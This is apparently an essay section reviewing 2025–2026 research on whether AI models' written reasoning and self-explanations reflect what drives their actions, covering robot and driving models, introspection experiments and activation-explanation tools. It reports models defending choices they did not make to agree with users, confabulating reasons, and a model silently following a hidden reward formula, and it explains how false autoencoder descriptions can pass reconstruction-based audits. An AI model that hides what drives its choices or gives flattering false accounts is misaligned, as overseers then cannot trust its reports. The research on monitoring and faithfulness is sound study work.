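Written reasoning had its largest effect on a simulated robot arm. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text before every ten steps of movement. They gave it ten tasks on the same simulated table, such as turning on a stove, and changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became, for example, "turn on the cream cheese box".

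| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

The wrong instruction lowered the robot's success rate by 85.8 percentage points, and inserting correct reasoning raised it again by 47.8 points. To get the correct reasoning, the researchers gave the same model the right instruction and the current image, then copied the text it wrote. This text was the only input that contained the original goal when the robot chose its movements. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points.

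Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal level, but success remained 38 points below that level. The experiment also makes two changes at once, removing wrong reasoning and supplying correct reasoning. Testing the wrong instruction with no reasoning would separate their effects.

People can use this kind of influence to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues rewrote a different robot's reasoning based on human feedback, raising its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

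### The same robot with the right instruction

Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA too, but with correct instructions, and found almost the opposite. Over the same 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of these differences was statistically significant.

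The edits changed the robot's gripper commands in 19% to 27% of cases, but the changes didn't match the text. In a larger set of episodes, when the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and didn't move detectably in the rest. This measure covers only the next ten steps, so a plan to grasp something counts as not followed if the arm is still on its way. That could explain many of the cases without movement, but not why the gripper moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

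The two studies are compatible because the robot needed its text for different things in each. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the instruction was wrong and the robot could have done any of ten tasks at the table, so only the text identified the right one. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the robot could get its goal from the instruction and use the images to see where objects were.

Other results from Trinh and colleagues support this explanation. In an earlier run, putting wrong objects into the reasoning lowered scores on these ten tasks by 19.3 points, even though the instruction was correct. The drop was only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other sets of tasks, where the right action depends less on language because the scene or a shared goal determines more of it. Drops that small would be hard to detect in 100 episodes. OpenREAD fits the same pattern, since the inserted reasons affected its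 path only when the researchers hid the images.

This is discouraging for the car that brakes for a child. The cameras already show the child, so a sentence about the child adds little for the planner. The sentence about the yellow arrow could be more useful, because the images showed two lights and the text identified which one applied to the car. The text is more likely to matter when the images are ambiguous, such as about which signal to obey, than in an emergency stop.

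### Can training tie the action to the reason?

The two Alpamayo models share a design, but according to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 went through an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Negating the stated decision moved its path by 0.60 metres, compared with 0.10 metres for Alpamayo-R1, and deleting the text mattered less. So training can probably make a path depend more on what the text means. Chembu and colleagues report that the reward used for Alpamayo includes a score for how well the path matches the text, which may have contributed.

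This reward may also have made Alpamayo 1.5 worse at answering questions. The model answered 36.9% of the questions in *CausalDriveBench* correctly, while a general-purpose model from the family it is based on answered 70.6%. OpenREAD, whose reward graded answers separately from driving, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between text and path discourages correct explanations that don't fit typical driving. Their evidence comes from three models, none of which they retrained with a different reward.

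Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve an Alpamayo model's driving without improving its reasoning. They tested the model on 200 scenes before and after this training. The later version often planned better paths even when its reasoning text was no better or did not match the scene. They therefore built a critic called Pinocchio to reward consistent reasoning directly.

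### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues start from an ideal in which each stage depends only on the one before:

p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Here o is what the car observes, z₁ is a description of the scene, z₂ is a justification, z₃ is a manoeuvre such as "yield", and a is the path. In this formula the images can affect the path only through the text, whereas in Manalu and colleagues' formula they can affect it directly. If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right.

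Taken literally, this ideal would require a car to plot its path from a few words without seeing the road, so no practical car could meet it. Foutter and colleagues use it to derive checks that a critic can apply to finished examples:

1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
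5. Does the path fit the justification?

The fifth check catches paths that match the manoeuvre label but not the reason. If the manoeuvre is "keep lane" and the justification is a cyclist ahead, a car that speeds up in its lane could pass the fourth check but should fail the fifth.

They prove that a policy that meets the ideal will pass every check, provided the judge makes no mistakes. In such a policy, each stage comes only from the one before, so its contents should be traceable to earlier stages. A policy that fails a check therefore doesn't meet the ideal. But passing all five checks doesn't prove that a policy meets it, because the path may still come from something other than the text.

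The proof assumes that each stage produced from the previous one is consistent with it. But a badly trained policy might turn left whenever it writes "turn right". Its text would completely control the path, but the policy would fail the fourth check. So even the claim that consistency is necessary holds only for policies whose steps follow sensibly from one another.

To train the critic, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the majority judgment of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained driving models with different rewards on scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

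| Reward used in training | Passed all five checks | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Adding Pinocchio increased the path error by about 4% compared with rewarding accurate paths alone. The gain in consistency is harder to judge because Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the results. A model could have learned to satisfy Gemini's particular standards.

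A test with added hazards comes closer to showing what the models respond to. The researchers used an image generator to insert dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 scenes, then checked whether each model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five successes against three. The difference could easily be due to chance, and all the models failed in more than 90% of scenes.

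### Short codes instead of sentences

Another approach replaces the model's sentences with codes. In *XCoT-VLA*, by He, Tang and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, the model writes two to six codes from a fixed list before it plots its path. For a right turn near a pedestrian, the codes might stand for "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to a hazard".

The codes are much faster to produce than sentences. On a high-end graphics card, writing the codes took at most 66.3 milliseconds, within the 83.3 milliseconds available to a car that plans 12 times a second. Sentences of up to 80 pieces of text took about 280 to 307 milliseconds. In lane changes, the average sideways error at the end of the path was 0.65 metres with codes, 0.77 with sentences and 1.62 with neither.

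The codes may also influence the path more than sentences do because of how the researchers made the training examples. They had several vision-language models suggest reasons for what a car did in a recording, including what it did over the next few seconds. A program then turned the action and the most widely agreed reason into codes. The planner received these codes during training, and they contained hints about the future path that the images might not, so training would have encouraged it to use them.

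However, this method trains the model on reasons that other models generated after the fact, which may not be the human driver's reasons. Some codes, such as "decelerate", describe an action without giving a reason. The planner also receives the images, so better accuracy doesn't show that it follows the codes. The paper reports no test of whether changing a code changes the path. One easy test would be to replace "change lane to the left" with "keep lane". Such tests are simpler to run with a fixed list of codes than with free text.

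### Rewarding dependence on the text

Training could also reward a model directly for depending on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with a language model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The setting is simpler than driving, but it also involves a choice of when to act. Their reward was

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

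where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise. Dependence is 1 if the model makes a different decision when someone cuts its reasoning short, and 0 if the decision stays the same.

The extra reward did not make the model depend more on the content of its reasoning, or make its decisions clearly better. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever its content. In another test, cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more. Without its usual reasoning, the model tended to speak at almost every opportunity. AutoVLA's path similarly responded more to missing text than to a changed decision.

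The content of the reasoning did have a modest effect. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning brought decisions closer to the usual ones than filler did. Probes also suggested that the model reached its decision while writing. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than a classifier that saw only the conversation (0.63). After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.98, although by then it could have detected the decision from the text itself.

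A version trained to decide without writing anything performed better overall than the version that reasoned first. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9%, but interrupted slightly more often when it should have stayed silent. Developers who want the best decisions may therefore choose this version, even though it writes no reasoning for them to check. A probe could predict its decision almost perfectly before it produced any output.

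Mendi and Bent recommend basing such rewards on tests that separate content from format. Even a well-designed reward would be risky in a car, because a policy that follows its written reasoning more closely will also follow the mistakes in it more closely. The success rate of Trinh and colleagues' robot fell by 20.8 points when its reasoning named the wrong objects, although its instruction was correct. If a car writes that the road is clear while its cameras show a child, it should brake, even though this would make its stated reasoning unfaithful.

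## Can a model say what drove a decision it made without written reasoning?

Language models can answer many questions without writing out their reasoning first, and they will explain an answer afterwards if asked. Unlike the voice assistant in a Waymo car, a language model is then explaining its own answer, so it might have information that an outsider lacks.

Mental arithmetic shows that a model may explain an answer without using information about how it was computed. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

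Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain sums, but had to develop its own method of adding internally. Anyone who has been to school could have given the same explanation, so it fails Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge. If "How did you work that out?" is taken to mean "How does one work that out?", Claude's answer is correct, but it is false as an account of what the network did.

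Claude might have been able to explain its answer more accurately. A model answers a question about its earlier answer in new forward passes, and attention lets these passes use activations from earlier in the conversation. Some trace of the two routes may therefore have been available, but Claude could give the usual explanation without using it.

### A choice that never took place

Sometimes a model has nothing to report. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open-weight models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

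These answers cannot have been reports of earlier choices. A language model's parameters are fixed, so its activations depend only on the text so far. That text was the same in every run until the final question, including the word "DONE", which the experimenter supplied. The model therefore could not have settled on option 8 in one run and option 3 in another before the question was asked.

The models could stick to a secret choice when they had one. When the prompt stated that the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes the same lack of a prior choice in the guessing game 20 Questions. The model doesn't pick an object at the beginning, although teachers who watched the game asked how it does, so the same questions and answers can end with it revealing a lamp or a car.

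Shkolnikov also chose an option by a random draw from the model's probabilities, added it to the conversation and asked for the reason. The models explained whichever option the draw had produced, giving reasons when there had been none. In a control, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it (8 is an even number), and the models repeated that reason.

Random draws matter for other fast decisions too. Suppose a driving policy gives a 50% probability to passing an obstacle on the left and 50% to passing it on the right, and a random draw selects left. The obstacle may explain why the car didn't drive straight on, but only the draw explains why it went left instead of right. A model that gives any other reason for choosing left over right is confabulating.

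### Defending the wrong answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment, in which people defend choices they did not make, for fifteen language models. Each model compared two chatbot replies, chose the better one and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model it had chosen the other reply ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that reply stronger.

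Nine of the models almost always objected to the false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen reply B because B was an attempt to steer the discussion towards a solution. When Wu claimed the model had chosen A, it praised A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. Like people, models were more likely to accept the claim when their original preference was weak.

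People doing a similar task noticed only 9% of the swaps, but the models had an easier job because they could read their first answer in the conversation. Wu therefore ran a version in which the first answer was just a label, such as "B". Four models accepted the false claim significantly more often in this version, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six almost always objected in both versions.

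Wu infers that some models had been checking the claim against their written reasons instead of monitoring themselves. But the bare label also contradicted the claim, so the models that accepted the claim could have rejected it from the label alone. They may have been going along with the user. In another test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, and the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

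So a model may object to a swap only because it has read the conversation, or accept one only because it tends to agree. A better test would change the model's internal state without changing the text.

### A word put in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed several Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically said the word was an accident.

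The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence, computing from scratch what it would have said, and finding that "bread" was unlikely. Or it could have used its activations from before the reply, which already contained information about the word it was going to say.

To find out, Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into those earlier activations using concept injection, a form of the steering that Cox and colleagues used. Lindsey took the model's activations on a prompt about bread and subtracted its average activations on prompts about other things. Lindsey then added a multiple of the difference at one layer while the model read the sentence. A larger multiple makes the injection stronger.

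Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept "bread" as the word it had intended, even though the text had not changed. A model that only reread the text should have kept denying that it had intended the word.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept reduced denials more than injecting an unrelated one did. Injecting it only after the reply, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. So the model's report partly depended on what it described, the model's internal state before the word appeared. Nobody has shown such a causal link for Claude's account of addition.

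The model also made up explanations for why "bread" had come to mind. In one case it gave its reason confidently, and in another it offered a bizarre reason and then backed away from it. The experiment therefore suggests that the model had some access to what it had been about to say, but not to the reason it had been about to say it.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lindsey also told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and they essentially never claimed to detect one when Lindsey had injected nothing. When Lindsey injected the concept of text in capitals, for example, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported detecting something before it had written any word connected with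 the concept, so it was not just inferring the injection from its own text.

Failures were still the norm. Opus 4 and 4.1 were also the most capable models in the study, so later models may do better.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported detecting up to 53.9% of the injections, depending on the layer, but it never named more than 13.9% of the concepts correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses were not related to the injected concepts, as would be expected if the model had partial information about them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then makes up the concept it names.

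Some of the detections may mean even less, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one layer where it did distinguish the two, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the injection probably did more than make it agree with strange suggestions.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly editing its activations. Four open-weight models frequently misclassified these trials as injections, despite instructions to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models detect unusual states, whatever the cause.

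A general alarm of this kind could be useful after a faulty decision, because it could at least show that something odd had happened. It would not help explain an ordinary decision, where the question is which of several normal considerations mattered.

### Preferences set at random

The best evidence that models have some information about their own decisions comes from an experiment in which the researchers set the preferences behind those decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers and gave each one a type of purchase to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and Macbeth preferred the condo with the higher weighted sum. A weight of −80 on ceiling height would mean that Macbeth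 strongly preferred low ceilings.

The experiment then had three steps:

1. Train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of the 100 characters. The training examples showed only the choices, never the weights.
2. Have the models make 50 new choices for each character, and work out which weights best reproduce those choices. These are the weights the models actually used.
3. In separate conversations, ask the models how heavily they weigh each attribute, and compare their answers with the weights from step 2.

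The stockbrokers who reported their own weights might only have been reciting the rules of their trade. The models couldn't have relied on similar general knowledge, because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings and dark rooms as the high ceilings and natural light that common sense would suggest. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, which were in other conversations.

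Common sense could still have helped the trained models guess their weights, since the training might not have fully replaced their original preferences. So Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences. These models serve as the outsider in Nisbett and Wilson's test. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights the trained models actually used.

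| Who reports the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The trained models' reports were far better than the outsiders' guesses, though a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so repeating answers from training would not have helped. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had instilled in them.

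### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Researchers call this kind of advantage privileged access. A model has it if its reports draw on its internal state and not just on information that an outsider could use equally well.

One simple test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without written reasoning, the fifth word of their own reply to a prompt, for example, or what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But a model can predict its own answer by computing it and reading off the part it needs, which other models can't do as well. This gives the model a real advantage in predicting what it will do, but doesn't show that it knows why.

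In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) went beyond predicting behaviour and trained several models to describe patterns in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One of the trained models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B itself. They used established methods to produce reference descriptions of what the patterns respond to, such as the names of cities. On patterns that none of the models had seen in training, the copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size from another company, scored 70.3, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored 74.1 at best.

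The differences were larger on whole activations, a kind of input the models had not been trained on. Scored on a different scale, the copy got 49.7, the large Llama model 33.8 and Qwen 21.1. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern when the models had to predict the effects of changing an activation or deleting part of the input.

However, close relatives of the model did about as well as the copy. Llama 3 8B, the previous version, scored 77.0 on the patterns and 49.3 on whole activations. The large model also did much better after the researchers trained a converter between its activations and those of the smaller one. So the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations, which different models can share. The researchers also gave the copy the activations to describe, as they would with a separate model that reads activations, so it did not have to find anything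 in itself. This is easier than recalling what led to its own last answer.

### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

If models only repeat descriptions of themselves that they learned earlier, those descriptions should go out of date when their behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling*, mainly on Qwen3 8B. They asked the model, for example, how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. They created training examples by running the model with and without the hint and recording the results. These examples stayed the same while training slightly changed how the model answered.

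Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training example states that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint. If it has only learned to give the explanation it was trained on, it will still give that explanation, which is now false. If its explanations depend on its current behaviour, it will say that the answer would stay the same.

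On new questions where the old and current explanations differed, the model gave the current one 79% of the time. It did so 82% of the time on questions about moral judgements and how their framing affected them, and 63% of the time on questions about refusing requests. It also explained its current behaviour better when other training deliberately changed that behaviour, even though its example explanations stayed the same.

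The result depended on a penalty that Guo and colleagues normally added during training to keep the model's answers close to its original ones. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. They think the training examples have to remain mostly true of the model while it learns from them, but one of their experiments, in which they varied the learning rate, counts against this explanation.

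They also tested whether the answers and explanations had common causes inside the network. They copied activations from one question into another and measured how far each copy moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.527 in the model trained without it. Some correlation is expected because the answer and explanation both depend on the same question, but the difference suggests that training with the penalty connected them more closely.

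One of the passenger's questions is which inputs made a difference, and these explanations answer it. The model may produce them by predicting what it would do without the hint, rather than by observing how it reached its answer. The explanation is still faithful if that prediction is correct.

### Stored facts about oneself

Singh and colleagues think the evidence doesn't show that models introspect. They start with studies in which models learn to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models' success need not reflect privileged access. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

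Plunkett and colleagues' experiment avoids this weakness because the question about condos contains no clue to Macbeth's preferences. Singh and colleagues accept that its controls are strong, but point out that the model's reports may come from stored knowledge about itself. While learning to choose for Macbeth, the model might also have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. It could then state this fact without observing how it makes any decision. Similarly, someone whose friends have told her she is impatient may explain a hasty purchase by her impatience without remembering what went through her mind.

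Explanations from stored facts can be accurate most of the time, but they fail when a decision is unusual. A model that drives a car might have correctly learned that it brakes for pedestrians. If it braked because of glare or a faulty memory chip while a pedestrian was nearby, the stored fact would lead it to give the pedestrian as the reason.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment cannot detect this failure. The models reported weights without first announcing a decision, and the researchers compared the average of ten such reports with weights estimated from 50 other choices. The correlation shows that the models can report their usual preferences, but not that they can identify what decided a particular choice.

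Singh and colleagues add that a model introspects only if it represents something about its own internal states, such as that its answer was a guess. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be reliable, and the activations would cause them, but the program would not be monitoring its own states in this sense.

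An explanation can be faithful without meeting this requirement. If a simple mechanism made a car report "pedestrian" when, and only when, a pedestrian had caused it to brake, the passenger could rely on its reports whether or not the car was introspecting. The possibility that a report comes from stored facts is the more serious problem for explanations, because such a report may not depend on what produced the decision.

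### Shared machinery for deciding and reporting

A stored fact might be separate from whatever drives the model's choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked inside models to see whether deciding and reporting use the same mechanism. They repeated the experiment with random preferences on Qwen3 32B, which answered each choice with a single letter and no written reasoning.

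The model learned to make good choices before it learned to describe them. Early in training, the weights it used already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the ones it used. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The researchers therefore had two versions of the model that both chose well, but only the later one described its choices accurately.

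They then taught each version the preferences of new characters, one at a time. They did this by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. After selecting cases with a clear contrast, they had 32 matched pairs of models. For each model, they scored how much every part of the adapter contributed to decisions and, separately, to reports. If a is the list of scores for decisions and b the list for reports, the similarity is

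similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This measure is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

The layers that decisions depended on may explain why some models reported more accurately than others. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate models. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. A model may only be able to report a preference if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to use. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, fit this explanation. It could not report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

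The contribution scores come from a version of Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues found unreliable for predicting the effects of changes. Atkinson and colleagues therefore checked the scores by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

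This is evidence against one version of the sceptical argument, which holds that the accurate models learned how to choose and, separately, a fact about how they choose. If that were true, the parts of the model that matter for choosing should contribute little to the reports, but they contribute a lot. The shared part could still be a stored preference, which the model uses both to choose a condo and to describe its preferences. The report would then be accurate because it draws on what drives the model's choices, but it would contain no information about any particular choice.

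All the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of accurate reporting from that of longer training. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the test can distinguish groups of models but cannot certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not depend on what drives its decisions.

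To test a report about a single decision, researchers would have to change what drove that decision and see whether the report changed too. Lindsey did this for the word a model was about to say. Guo and colleagues came closest to doing it for what influenced an answer, but their correlation averages over many questions and comes from a model they had trained to explain itself.

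## Can another model translate a network's internal state into words?

A network that makes a fast decision writes down no reasons, but engineers can save its activations. If the braking car had stored its network's activations from just before it braked, engineers could study them afterwards. They could use a probe to check whether the activations contained information about a pedestrian, but only if someone had thought to train a probe for pedestrians. Researchers have recently trained language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences, which might also include information nobody had thought to look for. Unlike a model reporting on itself, the translator is a separate model that receives the activations as input.

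### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it, as in the word game Taboo. The oracle could name the word from that model's activations.

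Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activations get into the oracle. The oracle's prompt contains ten placeholders followed by a question. At an early layer, the oracle has its own activations r at each placeholder. The program adds the other model's activations h, rescaled to the same length:

r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions the other model had received.

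An oracle can do well on such examples without detecting anything about how the other model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. In the car example, an oracle might work out from the activations that a child was in view and then guess, as a bystander would, that the car braked for the child.

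### Describing activations and rebuilding them

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being asked a question, so no question can suggest the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which Anthropic developed and uses to audit models before release. The method pairs two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone.

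Training works as follows:

1. Claude reads many snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbalizer describes a new activation h several times.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a rebuilt activation ĥ, and the program computes the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
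4. The verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the errors further. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

Claude never receives the activations, so the first step only teaches the verbalizer to write plausible explanations. The later steps reward it for including information that helps to rebuild the activations. Researchers measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

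1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever decided the action. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports signs of this problem when the model Qwen3-8B answered maths problems without writing any working. Early in the autoencoder's training, descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations increasingly mentioned a technique that suited the problem. Later they did so less often, even though the activations were being rebuilt more accurately.

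### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best evidence for these descriptions comes from editing them and using the edits to change what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it began the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

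The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and subtracting the original from the edited one gave a direction Δ. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the ends of the lines, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

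Adding a "mouse" direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

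This comes close to explaining a fast decision. The model gave only a number, the description suggested a reason behind it, and changing the activations that represented this reason changed the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support every case study with an independent method. They use descriptions to generate hypotheses and then test those hypotheses, much as Atrey and colleagues recommend for heat maps. Unlike a heat map, a description can refer to something that isn't in an image, such as a reward.

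### False descriptions that rebuild well

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. In one example, the text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis.

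The descriptions still contained enough information for an AI model, given nothing else, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options more than 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions in the text were more likely to be true.

Removing true claims also hurt the rebuilding more than removing false ones, yet training did not reduce the share of false claims. This share stayed about the same in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models, and it rose as the rebuilding improved in three models that Lek and colleagues retrained.

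*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment that more clearly separates whether an explanation is true from whether the internal state can be rebuilt from it. Researchers trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One first learned from Claude's usual guesses, and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, they explained nearly the same share of the variance (0.70 and 0.68), but an AI judge found 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible.

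To see how a false text can carry the needed information, imagine a verbalizer that writes "dog" whenever the activations represent a child, and "child" whenever they represent a dog. A reconstructor trained with it can learn to swap the words back, and so rebuild the activations perfectly from descriptions that are always wrong. Denamganaï proves this in general. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent way of exchanging one text for another. Then

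(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The symbol ∘ means applying the step on the right first. The exchange and its reversal cancel out, so no score based only on rebuilding can detect the false wording.

A mostly false description may also contain enough truth to be useful. Claude's false statements nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and those quotes may have helped the reconstructor more than the rest of the statements did.

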